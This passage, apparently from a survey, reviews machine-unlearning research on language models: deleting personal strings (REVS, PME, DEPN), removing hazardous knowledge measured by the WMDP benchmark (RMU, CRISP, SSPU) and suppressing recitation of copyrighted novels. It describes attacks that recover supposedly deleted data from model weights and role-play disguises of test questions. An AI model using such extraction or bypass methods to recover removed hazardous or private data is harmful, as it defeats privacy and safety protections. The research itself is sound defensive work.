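A little algebra shows what step 3 does. Let $u_t$ be the row of $U$ for token $t$, written as a column. If the columns of $U$ are independent, one pass gives

$$n^* = n + (\ell - u_t^\top n)\,(U^\top U)^{-1}u_t$$

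Every edited neuron therefore moves along the same direction, and the score of another token $s$ changes in proportion to $u_s^\top (U^\top U)^{-1} u_t$. The edit thus also changes the scores of tokens whose output vectors resemble that of $t$, whereas the effects of a ROME edit spread to similar keys.

The target receives only the fraction $u_t^\top (U^\top U)^{-1}u_t$ of the intended change. Llama 3's vectors have 4,096 numbers, too few to set 128,256 scores independently. The fraction therefore averages 4,096/128,256, or about 3 per cent, so REVS has to repeat the step.

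Unlike ROME, which ties its change to a key, REVS makes an edited neuron promote the token less in every text that activates it. The model may therefore get worse at producing other people's addresses that contain the same token. Targeting rare tokens limits this damage. When Ashuach and colleagues deleted email addresses from GPT-J, the overall score was 75.2 when they targeted the rarest tokens and 55.6 when they targeted the most common ones.

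### Numbers, email addresses and URLs

The REVS experiments measure efficacy by the target token's rank after the edit. A token in 60th place scores 60, and any token outside the top 100 scores 100. Each string has two target tokens, and only the higher of their scores counts. Specificity is the percentage of retained strings that the model still completes exactly. The unlearning score is the harmonic mean of efficacy and specificity, which stays low if either is low. For social security numbers, it also includes generalisation, measured on other sentences that contained the same number.

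The table shows the results on Llama 3. The version of MEMIT in this experiment lowers the probability of the target tokens instead of inserting a new answer.

| Strings | Method | Efficacy | Specificity | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | REVS | 98.88 | 82.17 | 89.58 |
| Social security numbers | MEMIT | 30.70 | 22.67 | 24.72 |
| Email addresses | REVS | 59.65 | 65.70 | 62.37 |
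| Email addresses | MEMIT | 63.63 | 24.84 | 35.43 |
| URLs | REVS | 78.22 | 30.94 | 44.25 |
| URLs | MEMIT | 34.37 | 11.98 | 17.52 |

REVS has a lower overall score on URLs than on email addresses, although it was better at making the model forget URLs. The score was lower because fewer than a third of the URLs the model was meant to keep survived. With email addresses, about two-thirds of the strings meant to be kept survived, but the deleted ones often still ranked in the top 100.

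Length may explain part of the damage to URLs. The dataset excludes URLs shorter than 40 characters, and a retained string counts as surviving only if the model reproduces all of it. If an edit left each token with a 98 per cent chance of being correct, a 10-token string would survive 82 per cent of the time and a 30-token string 55 per cent.

### What else differs between the datasets

The models learned these kinds of data in different ways, so the scores don't establish that numbers are the easiest personal data to delete. The social security numbers were synthetic and learned in fine-tuning, while the email addresses and URLs came from pretraining. Over four passes of fine-tuning, each number appeared 20 times in quick succession. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) includes repetition, model capacity and the length of the preceding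 text among the influences on how severely a model memorises personal data. Many of the sample email addresses come from copyright notices in source code. Programmers copy these notices from project to project, so the addresses probably appeared in many different contexts in the pretraining data.

The strength of the edits differed too. Ashuach and colleagues tuned the settings separately for social security numbers and email addresses, which led them to let REVS edit 130 neurons per layer for the numbers and 45 for the addresses. They reused the email settings for URLs to test whether they would transfer. Settings tuned for URLs might have reduced the damage to retained URLs.

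The ranking also depends on the method and the model. On Llama 3, REVS scored higher on social security numbers than on email addresses, while the other six methods did the reverse. On GPT-J, REVS scored almost the same on both (81.45 for social security numbers and 80.65 for email addresses), while MEMIT scored 78.07 and 70.05, respectively. The low scores for URLs are more consistent, since all seven methods scored lower on them than on email addresses, but every method reused its email settings for URLs.

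After REVS deleted social security numbers from Llama 3, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 47.8 to 44.2 per cent, while its MMLU score hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the GSM8K score fell because the targets were numerical. Arithmetic uses the same digits, so demoting them could easily affect it too.

### Reading the string from inside the edited model

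The researchers tried three attacks to test whether an attacker with access to the model's weights could still recover the strings. A logit-lens attack looks for the target among the highest- and lowest-ranked tokens at every layer. A delta attack looks for tokens whose scores change most between neighbouring layers. A perturbation attack inserts random characters into the prompt and then applies the logit lens. The resistance score combines all three attacks and uses the layer that reveals the most.

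REVS scored higher than MEMIT on social security numbers (99.3 to 55.2), URLs (82.8 to 45.3) and email addresses (72.0 to 70.6). Max-Entropy, a defence by Vaidehi Patil and colleagues, scored highest on email addresses, at 72.8.

These averages make the protection look stronger than it was. The delta attack already failed against the unedited Llama 3, which scored between 91 and 97 on it, so an edit had little left to prevent. The perturbation attack found most email addresses and URLs in the unedited model but hardly any social security numbers, where the unedited model scored 92. Evidently a few random characters were enough to disrupt the model's recall of the social security numbers it had been fine-tuned on.

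The logit-lens attack is the most informative. On Llama 3, REVS's score against it was the same as its efficacy, so an attacker could extract no more from the intermediate layers than from the final output. On GPT-J, efficacy for email addresses was 97.2 but the logit-lens score was 81.1, so some addresses were better hidden in the final output than in earlier layers. None of the attacks involved further training.

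### Editing the memorised passage

Whether a model reproduces a memorised phone number may depend more on the surrounding text than on the owner's name. Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, tested this on GPT-J and two smaller models, GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B. They prompted each model either with the 50, 100 or 200 tokens that came before the personal data in the training text, or with only the person's name in a phrase such as "the email address of ... is".

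GPT-J completed 161 phone numbers correctly when given 200 tokens of text, but none when given only a name. This supports the concern that Marta Kellner's name might be the wrong place to edit.

Private Memorization Editing (PME) therefore takes its key from the last token of the training passage. It replaces the private string with a dummy, such as "mail@domain.com". It sets its target state at the final layer, higher than MEMIT does, and divides the work among all the layers below. If $h_l$ is the original state after layer $l$ and $L$ is the last layer, the share given to layer $l$ is

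$$w_l = \frac{h_l^\top h_L}{\sum_{j=1}^{L-1} h_j^\top h_L}$$

Each layer's new value is $w_l h^*$, its share of the desired final state, and MEMIT's formula converts these values into changes to the model's weights. A layer gets a larger share if the running state there already points towards its final direction. Setting the shares this way takes one extra run of the model per string and avoids causal tracing, which the researchers reject partly because of Hase and colleagues' negative results.

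The table shows how many strings GPT-J still leaked after each edit. All the methods used 200-token passages for the edit itself. For MEMIT, the researchers used the nearest person's name in the passage as the subject.

| Strings | Length of test prompt | Before | PME | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 200 tokens | 537 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Email addresses | 50 tokens | 353 | 1 | 1 | 313 |
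| Phone numbers | 200 tokens | 161 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Phone numbers | 50 tokens | 99 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| URLs | 200 tokens | 168 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| URLs | 50 tokens | 112 | 2 | 39 | 112 |

GRACE worked on the exact prompts used in the edit but hardly at all on shorter ones. MEMIT did as well as PME on phone numbers, so an edit at a name can work even if the name alone doesn't make the model produce the number. However, MEMIT left more URLs recoverable with 50-token prompts than with 200-token ones, possibly because the shorter prompts often didn't include the name where it had made the edit.

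URLs were also the hardest strings for PME to remove from the smallest model, GPT-Neo 1.3B. After editing, it still completed 16 of the 75 URLs it had leaked, compared with none of 179 email addresses and one of 34 phone numbers. With REVS, URLs had been easier to remove than email addresses, but the two experiments define forgetting differently. Ruzzetti and colleagues generated the most probable token at each step and counted exact matches, so a string whose first token had dropped to second place would count as forgotten. The REVS tests would give that token a score of only 2 out of 100.

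The researchers also edited all 866 strings that GPT-J had leaked when prompted with 200 tokens of text. The model still leaked two of them after editing with PME and four after editing with MEMIT. PME changed ordinary writing less than MEMIT did. Its continuations of passages from books and Wikipedia scored about 0.9 for similarity to the original model's (1 means identical text), compared with 0.81 and 0.84 for MEMIT. But the experiment had no retain set of personal strings, so it can't show whether PME would damage other personal strings as REVS damaged other URLs.

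### Switching off privacy neurons

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, took the simpler approach of finding the neurons that contribute most to a private string and setting their activations to zero. Earlier work on knowledge neurons had looked at one token at a time, whereas DEPN uses the probability of the whole string. For a neuron with activation $\beta$, private string $Y$ and surrounding text $X$, the privacy score is

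$$\mathrm{Att}(w) = \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P\left(Y \mid X, \tfrac{j}{m}\beta\right)}{\partial w}, \qquad m = 20$$

DEPN raises a neuron from zero to its usual activation in 20 steps and averages how strongly a string's probability responds at each step. To delete many strings at once, it uses each string's scores as votes for neurons.

The researchers tested DEPN on BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, after fine-tuning it on emails from the company Enron. For phone numbers they measured exposure,

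$$e(c) = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \mathrm{rank}(c)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible numbers and $\mathrm{rank}(c)$ is the position of the real one when the model ranks them all. Each extra point means that the number is twice as near the top. DEPN cut average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78, which pushes a typical number about 60 times further down the list. A BERT model that had never seen the emails had an exposure of 1.58, so the number was still nearly 300 times nearer the top than it would have been without the training.

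For names, DEPN reduced a different score from 1.21 to 1.15, compared with 0.87 for the model that had never seen the emails. (The scale is unclear, because the published formula can't produce values above 1.) DEPN closed about 42 per cent of the gap to that model for phone numbers and 18 per cent for names. This comparison of two kinds of personal data is cleaner than most because the model, fine-tuning data and method were the same, but the different measures still make it hard to interpret.

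DEPN, which zeroes neurons, hardly affected BERT's performance on other Enron emails. Zeroing was much more harmful when Ashuach and colleagues tried it in GPT-J in place of REVS's editing step. Zeroing five neurons gave an efficacy of 73.8 on email addresses but left the model unable to complete any of the retained ones. A neuron that helps produce one address may help produce many others. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) argues that such scores can't show whether neurons are specific to personal data or encode context, unless one compares them with scores from a model trained without personal data.

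Switching off neurons found with English text, as DEPN does here, also protects personal data less well in other languages. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, fine-tuned three models on invented English profiles and questioned them in six languages. They measured leakage by averaging 1 divided by the rank of each correct token, so a token ranked second scores 0.5. DEPN reduced this score by 23.2 per cent in English but by only 10.0 to 13.8 per cent in the other five languages.

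The reason may be that private information, as seen through the logit lens, started to appear in the middle layers, where the models' internal states were similar across languages, and took a language-specific form near the end. Dong and colleagues therefore switched off both the privacy neurons common to all six languages and those specific to each language. This reduced average leakage by 23.3 to 31.6 per cent, depending on the model, but made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. In English alone, the method did little better than DEPN. After the edit, average leakage was still between 0.43 and 0.47, so the correct tokens often remained near the top of the ranking.

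### Addresses that anyone could guess

Some of that remaining leakage may come from the question rather than the model's memory. In one sample profile from Dong and colleagues' dataset, the person's email address is their first name, an underscore and their surname, followed by the name of an email provider. A model that had never seen the profile could produce most of the address by copying the name from the question.

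Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, examined this problem in 32 languages. When they controlled for words in the prompt that hinted at the target, models reconstructed personal data much less often. They conclude that such cues explain previously reported leaks better than memorisation does. The GPT-J tests that supplied only names fit this view. The most successful prompt, which imitated an email header, produced 68 correct email addresses, while no prompt produced a phone number.

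Suppose Marta Kellner's email address could plausibly have any of ten formats at any of five providers. Someone who has never seen it has a one-in-50 chance of guessing it, compared with one in ten million for a random seven-digit phone number. Measured as exposure, a model can gain at most $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits, from memorising the address, and about 23.3 bits from memorising the number. An edit can delete what the model learned about which of the 50 addresses is right, but not the conventions that narrow the guess to those 50.

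That would satisfy the retraining standard, but to meet the output standard, the editor would also have to stop the model from guessing correctly. Doing so can reveal the real address, because an attacker could identify it if it ranked at the very bottom while 49 other plausible addresses ranked normally. The logit-lens attack in the REVS experiments includes the lowest-ranked tokens, so it can detect such excessive demotion.

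REVS mainly targets the guessable part of an address and leaves the domain unchanged. In the invented example above, both target tokens are fragments of David Lewis's name. In eight of ten randomly chosen examples, Llama 3 edited with REVS wrote a different but plausible address, and in the other two it gave a generic placeholder. These substitutes make the text look natural, but one could be another real address of the same person, or a stranger's.

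Deleting an address from a model does not keep it secret if the model can still guess it. A phone number is much harder to guess, so deleting it is nearly enough to stop the model from producing it.

### Erasure requests

The experiments with REVS, PME and the cross-lingual method all used openly available models, and none of the three papers describes a developer editing a deployed model's weights to honour an erasure request. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that developers often block or filter certain keywords instead, which leaves the information in the model. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which a filter blocked every word-for-word copy of memorised text, but the information could still be extracted by slightly changing the style of the prompt.

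To use an edit, a company would first have to find the person's data. PME requires the passages that came before each string. A company that kept its training data should have these passages, but outsiders usually don't. Even with the data, finding the right passages could be difficult. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) points out that many pretraining datasets have no documentation of the personal information they contain.

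Requests would also arrive over months or years, so each edit would change a model that earlier edits had already altered. The REVS experiments deleted all their targets before testing the model, and scores for email addresses and URLs generally fell as the number of targets grew. Ruzzetti and colleagues leave the effects of repeated edits over time to future research.

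## Multiple-choice tests on hazardous knowledge

Researchers who try to remove hazardous knowledge test the edited model with multiple-choice questions, because knowledge of how to make a weapon, unlike a phone number, is not an exact string that a tester can search for. They count the removal as a success if the model does no better than guessing on questions about the dangerous field and still does well in other subjects.

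### The WMDP benchmark

The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

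A public exam on building weapons would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, lies close to it or forms one component of it. For veridin, the invented poison, a question might cover the chemistry of a less dangerous related compound. The benchmark relies on the assumption that a model without this surrounding knowledge will also lack the dangerous part. Li and colleagues say that a low-scoring model probably can't help much with misuse, but that a high-scoring model isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

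Guessing gives a score of 25 per cent. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy $a$ is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

On a four-option test, a score of 40 per cent means that the model can answer only a fifth of the questions without guessing. A score far below 25 per cent would be a sign that the knowledge remains, because a model has to be able to identify the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

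A broken model that always picks the same letter also scores about 25 per cent, so experimenters test general knowledge too, usually with MMLU. But MMLU is also multiple choice and can miss serious damage. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove cybersecurity knowledge from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Its MMLU score fell only from 56.8 to 50.9 per cent, but its score on GSM8K, which requires it to work out answers to mathematics problems, fell from 43.8 to 0.8 per cent.

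Removal experiments usually leave out chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* explains that its designers were unsure whether the safety benefit of removing chemistry knowledge would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses much the same design, with WMDP's documents on biology and cybersecurity as the forget set, Wikipedia text as the retain set, and MMLU to check for damage.

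### Why single-fact edits fit poorly

ROME and its successors need a list of facts, but WMDP supplies documents, which someone would first have to turn into triples. WMDP's forget corpus for biology consists of scientific papers on expert-level virology, and the one for cybersecurity of passages from GitHub.

Editing a model's answers to the exam questions would lower its score, but the result would be misleading. The questions were deliberately written to exclude the most hazardous material, so the model could still know it. This approach would also take thousands of edits, and 20 separate edits with ROME or MEMIT were enough to ruin Llama 2.

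Much of the knowledge targeted for removal is also dual-use, meaning it has both harmless and harmful uses. Work on modified viruses contributes to gene therapy, and people who defend computer networks need to know how attacks work. Li and colleagues warn that removing cybersecurity knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers, and tried to write questions about knowledge used mainly for attacks.

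Hazardous knowledge can still be hard to separate from ordinary knowledge of the same subject. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied Representation Rerouting, a method similar to RMU, to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using WMDP's cybersecurity corpus. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to 25.2 per cent, while scores for mathematics, trivia and MMLU as a whole hardly changed on average. But on MMLU's ordinary computer security questions, the model scored only 22.7 per cent, no better than guessing. This loss was hard to see in the overall score because MMLU covers dozens of subjects.

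The same method did less damage in biology. Llama 3's score fell from 71.0 to 29.2 per cent on hazardous biology and from 74.3 to 57.6 per cent on college biology. Mistral's score on college biology fell only from 72.9 to 69.7 per cent.

### Weakening the features of a topic

Some methods search for internal patterns associated with a whole topic, rather than changing one fact at a time. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few of its thousands of "features". Because so few are active at once, a single feature often corresponds to a recognisable topic, such as viruses.

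Some of the researchers behind REVS developed one of these methods, which Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, describe. CRISP runs a target corpus and a retain corpus through the model and records which features become active. For each feature $f$, it calculates

$$\Delta\phi(f) = \phi_T(f) - \phi_R(f), \qquad \rho(f) = \frac{A_T(f)}{A_R(f) + \epsilon}$$

where $\phi$ is the number of tokens on which the feature is active, $A$ is its total activation, $T$ and $R$ stand for the target and retain corpora, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A feature that responds to full stops may be active thousands of times in both corpora, so its $\Delta\phi$ is close to zero. CRISP takes the features with the largest $\Delta\phi$ and keeps those whose $\rho$ exceeds a threshold.

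It then trains a LoRA, the pair of small added matrices described earlier, to lower the chosen features' activation on the target corpus while keeping the running state on the retain corpus close to the original. Training also preserves the model's final state on a small set of sentences about the topic, so that the model can still write fluently about it. The autoencoder is no longer needed after training, whereas some other methods have to adjust features while the model runs.

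Wang and colleagues call their method SSPU. It is closer to RMU, which pushes the running state on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector. SSPU selects features that are strongly active on the forget set and features that are hardly active on it, and builds a set of directions from each group. Let the columns of $U_\perp$ be perpendicular unit vectors covering the directions of the inactive features. For a random vector $r$, the new target for the running state is

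$$c = \gamma \, \frac{U_\perp U_\perp^\top r}{\|U_\perp U_\perp^\top r\|}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push. The model should then process hazardous text as if it had nothing to do with the topic. A further penalty discourages weight changes outside the directions of the strongly active features.

Wang and colleagues compute the two sets of directions separately, so the sets aren't guaranteed to be perpendicular to each other, although the paper describes them that way. The target $c$ could therefore still contain some of the topic that SSPU is supposed to remove.

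These methods are localised in a different sense from ROME. CRISP selects features, and training determines how the weights change. SSPU trains part of the feed-forward blocks in layers 1 to 3 and uses features to limit how those weights change.

### Scores beside RMU

The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Related subjects" are MMLU questions on biology or computer science at high-school and college level.

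| Model and domain | Method | Hazardous questions | Related subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 |
| | RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 |
| | CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cybersecurity | Original | 41.0 | 54.0 | 61.2 |
| | RMU | 33.7 | 55.0 | 61.2 |
| | CRISP | 29.4 | 53.0 | 58.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biology | Original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 |
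| | RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| | CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, cybersecurity | Original | 33.9 | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| | RMU | 28.7 | 36.0 | 44.8 |
| | CRISP | 27.3 | 38.0 | 46.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B (chat version), cybersecurity | Original | 37.6 | not reported | 56.8 |
| | RMU | 27.1 | not reported | 56.0 |
| | SSPU | 23.9 | not reported | 55.6 |

CRISP's clearest advantage is in preserving knowledge of related biology. On Llama 3.1, it lowered the model's score in that area by 2.7 points, compared with 9.1 for RMU, and it also removed slightly more of the hazardous knowledge. The comparison seems reasonably fair, because Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method and used a separate half of the questions to choose the best.

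CRISP and RMU both removed less in cybersecurity than in biology, but the gap is smaller when measured as a share of the original score above chance. CRISP lowered Llama 3.1's score by 37 points in biology but only 12 in cybersecurity. However, the original model had much less cybersecurity knowledge to remove. By the formula for guessing, it knew about 58 per cent of the biology answers and only 21 per cent of the cybersecurity ones. As a share of the original score above chance, CRISP removed 86 per cent in biology and 73 per cent in cybersecurity, and RMU removed 78 and 45 per cent.

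SSPU's score of 23.9 per cent amounts to complete removal on this test, since guessing on about 2,000 questions would often score a point or so away from 25 per cent. SSPU also preserved more of the model's accuracy on GSM8K than RMU did, at 42.1 per cent compared with 39.8. Wang and colleagues then disguised the questions, for example as role play or part of a story, and SSPU's accuracy stayed at or below 25 per cent. When they instead suppressed a feature only while the model was running, accuracy rose from 29.9 per cent on the ordinary questions to between 33 and 42 per cent on the disguised ones. They tested SSPU only on cybersecurity, so these results don't show whether it works equally well in biology.

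Multiple-choice scores also don't measure how well the edited model writes. In one of Ashuach and colleagues' examples, a model had to continue a harmless sentence about viruses needing host cells. After RMU it repeated words meaninglessly, while after CRISP it wrote an ordinary textbook explanation. But CRISP also made the model's writing noticeably less fluent on average. An AI judge rated the fluency of Llama 3.1's writing on biology at 1.24 out of 2 before editing, 0.77 after CRISP and 0.56 after RMU.

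A single feature can mix topics. CRISP selected one Gemma feature that was automatically described as relating to flowers but also responded to text about viral replication, and another that was described as relating to financial crises but also responded to text about poisoning and terrorism. Training on the retain corpus may protect the harmless uses of such a feature, but only if the corpus contains them.

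### What the forget corpus covers

WMDP's exam and its forget corpus are separate collections. A removal method learns from the corpus, so its exam score depends on whether the corpus contains the knowledge that the questions test. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, checked this by searching the corpus for distinctive words of at least seven letters or digits from each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9 per cent of the biology questions but only 46.1 per cent of the cybersecurity questions.

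Many of the cybersecurity matches were coincidences. Hu and colleagues examined five and found only one where the document contained information relevant to the answer. In another, "address" meant a location in a computer's memory in the question but the number that identifies a network device in the document. One question required the output of a short program, which a model has to calculate rather than recall from a document.

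From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the corpus teaches the answers to 10 to 15 per cent of the cybersecurity questions. The estimate is very rough, because even if the five matches had been a random sample, one relevant match in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 and 72 per cent. They also didn't inspect any biology matches, some of which must be coincidences too. But a search for exact words can miss a document that teaches the answer in different words.

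A simple calculation shows how much the corpus could matter. Suppose a model knows 60 per cent of the answers in both domains, so that it scores 70 per cent on each exam. Suppose also that an ideal method removes everything in the corpus and nothing else. If the corpus covers a share $c$ of the questions, the new score is

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.6 \times (1 - c)$$

If $c$ is set to the keyword figures, the score falls to 28 per cent in biology and 49 per cent in cybersecurity. If the corpus actually contains the information needed to answer only an eighth of the cybersecurity questions, the score there stays at 64 per cent. The same method would then seem to succeed in biology and fail in cybersecurity, even though the model stored both kinds of knowledge in the same way.

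Hu and colleagues have a stake in this explanation, because their own method, SHRED, lowered cybersecurity scores by only about 3 to 5 points. SHRED targets the least predictable tokens in each document, which tend to be names, dates and technical terms, so it can't affect a concept that the documents never mention. The explanation fits SHRED well, but RMU achieves much larger reductions with the same corpus. Hu and colleagues suggest that RMU disrupts reasoning about the whole domain, including knowledge that isn't in the corpus. Barez and colleagues cite a supporting finding that much of RMU's effect comes from noise it adds to the running state when the text is hazardous, rather than from removing the knowledge.

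### The same method with different corpora

Zhu and colleagues tested more directly how much the corpus matters by keeping the method the same and changing the documents. One alternative corpus was a set of key facts that GPT-4o-mini listed when given little more than the name of the domain.

| Mistral 7B | Before | RMU with WMDP's corpus | RMU with the list of key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 67.5% | 30.9% | 45.7% |
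| Hazardous cybersecurity | 41.5% | 24.4% | 23.0% |

In cybersecurity, the simple list worked as well as WMDP's corpus. In biology it was much less effective, and on Llama 3 it had no effect. The biology score there stayed at 71.2 per cent, whereas WMDP's corpus lowered it to 27.8 per cent. Someone who tested only the simple lists would conclude that biology knowledge is harder to remove than cybersecurity knowledge.

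The cybersecurity result also supports Hu and colleagues' account of RMU. A short list of basic facts can't contain the answers to most of the questions, so the documents probably work more as examples of the topic than as a list of what to delete. If so, RMU doesn't need documents that cover most of the hazardous facts, but it is also likely to affect harmless material on the same topic.

The same domain can seem harder to remove in one experiment than in another, even when both use RMU and WMDP's documents. In cybersecurity, Ashuach and colleagues' RMU edit removed less than half of Llama 3.1's above-chance score, while Zhu and colleagues' edit reduced Mistral's score to chance. The two experiments used different models and different retain sets. Ashuach and colleagues protected GitHub passages on subjects such as databases, which are much closer to the hazardous material than the Wikipedia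 text that Zhu and colleagues used. Protecting such closely related material may have made the hazardous knowledge harder to remove.

### Rebuilding a capability from harmless knowledge

Barez and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would apply even if the forget corpus covered every exam question. A capability combines many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless. A model that has lost one method of making veridin might therefore work out another from the chemistry it still has, or rebuild a method of attacking computers from basic programming. Removing that knowledge too would make the model useless for chemistry and programming.

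They add that removal can weaken a model's safeguards. For example, a model that no longer understands security flaws may not recognise them in the code it writes. They therefore see more promise in removing data, as in privacy cases, than in controlling capabilities.

The evidence that a model can rebuild a hazardous capability after losing it is mostly indirect. The position paper by Barez and colleagues contains no experiment in which this happens. The closest support comes from Wei and colleagues, who showed that supposedly deleted encyclopaedic facts often still followed from others the model knew. Those chains of inference had at most three links, but a practical plan to cause harm would need many more steps, including some that depend on hands-on skill.

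The WMDP results seem to be evidence that a model can't easily rebuild removed knowledge from what it retains. After CRISP, Llama 3.1 kept nearly all of its general biology but could answer few of the hazardous questions, so what it retained was evidently not enough to work out the answers. But each question only requires choosing one of four options, not planning or carrying out a task. The test therefore measures separate pieces of knowledge rather than the ability to combine them, which is what the objection is about. The edited models in these experiments were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and a more capable model would probably be better at filling gaps by reasoning.

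The claim about privacy has better experimental support, at least for phone numbers, which PME almost eliminated from GPT-J's output. The support is weaker for email addresses, because a model can often guess them. Private information is therefore the easier case mainly when it is an arbitrary string. Barez and colleagues also accept that existing checks give only probabilistic assurance that personal data has been removed.

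People who want to remove whole domains can reply that removing expert-level knowledge would help even if misuse remained possible, as long as it left a would-be attacker with more steps to work out and more ways to fail. Li and colleagues also point out that users can often bypass a model's training to refuse harmful requests, but that this achieves little if the model no longer has the knowledge. They report that models with lower WMDP scores were less capable of malicious use, which suggests that the exam measures something relevant despite its format.

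One proposed answer to the dual-use problem is to offer two versions of the model. Ordinary users would get the edited one, while approved users such as virologists and security professionals would get the original. The developer could then remove more of the surrounding knowledge, including some harmless pieces that a model might use to rebuild a capability, with less harm to the people who need it. This works only if the developer can check who its users are and keep the original weights private.

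## Text-continuation tests on copyrighted works

To find out whether a model has memorised a book, researchers give it the opening of a passage and measure how much of the rest it reproduces. This is simpler than setting an exam on hazardous knowledge, because the printed text supplies the right answer. But a model can know a novel's plot and characters without being able to recite a page of it, and US copyright law mostly does not restrict that kind of knowledge. A removal method may stop a model from reciting the text without removing its knowledge of the plot, or do the reverse, so researchers need to score the two separately.

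### Scoring a continuation

Under the strictest test, a passage counts as memorised only if the model, given the opening and picking the most probable token at every step, reproduces the rest exactly. A deletion therefore counts as successful if even one word changes, though the model may still reproduce the remainder of the passage.

A softer measure, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If the series has $m$ words and the two texts have $a$ and $b$, the score is

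$$\frac{2m}{a+b}$$

Suppose a sentence in *The Ferryman's Ledger* ends "the names of the drowned in red ink", and the model writes "the names of the living in red chalk". The texts share six of their eight words in order, so the ROUGE-L score is 75 per cent, while an exact-match test would give zero. But a model that had never seen the novel would also get a ROUGE-L score above zero, because English sentences tend to share words such as "the" and "of".

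### Words and plot

The Harry Potter novels became a standard test case after Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich published *Who's Harry Potter?* in 2023. Their method first trains a copy of the model further on the books, until the copy knows them too well. The words that the copy favours more than the original model does are presumably the ones specific to the books. If $p$ is the original model's probability for a word and $p_r$ is the copy's, the new probability is

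$$p - \alpha(p_r - p)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Say the original model gives "ledger" 50 per cent and "book" 30 per cent, and the copy gives them 80 and 10. With $\alpha = 1$, "ledger" drops to 20 per cent and "book" rises to 50, so the model now writes the ordinary word.

The edited model did well on the inventors' own measure of forgetting, which they called familiarity. In later tests, however, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* reports that the edited model answered questions about Harry Potter about as well as the original did.

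*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that scores verbatim memorisation and knowledge separately. For verbatim memorisation, it gives the model the start of a passage and compares the continuation with the original by ROUGE-L. For knowledge, it scores the model's answers to questions that GPT-4 wrote from excerpts of the text. The forget sets are the Harry Potter novels (about 1.1 million tokens) and BBC news articles (0.8 million tokens). The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set, which had not been in that model's pretraining data. They also trained a reference model on only the retain set, which for the novels consists of pages from a fan wiki.

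The table shows some of the results. "Retained" is the score on questions about the retain set. The first version of NPO adds ordinary training on the retain set, and the second adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that set.

| | Novels: words | Novels: knowledge | Novels: retained | News: words | News: knowledge | News: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
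| Reference model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| NPO with penalty | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 |

On the novels, the Who's Harry Potter method reduced recitation almost to the reference level and left nearly all the knowledge in place. NPO with retain training did the same on the news articles. However, neither method consistently removed only the wording. On the news articles, Who's Harry Potter cut knowledge of the articles by two-thirds, but it also halved the retained score, so much of that loss was probably general damage. On the novels, NPO with retain training removed all the targeted material, along with two-thirds of what it was supposed to keep.

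Scores of 18.0 for words and 55.7 for knowledge fall well short of the retraining standard, since the reference model scores only 28.9 on the knowledge questions, but they might satisfy a publisher who objects only to recitation. The two scores also overlap a little in what they measure. One sample knowledge question asks what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the answer is a line of dialogue, so some of the "knowledge" is recall of the author's words.

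When Lee and colleagues removed four batches of news articles one after another, the models generally lost more of the knowledge they were meant to keep after each batch.

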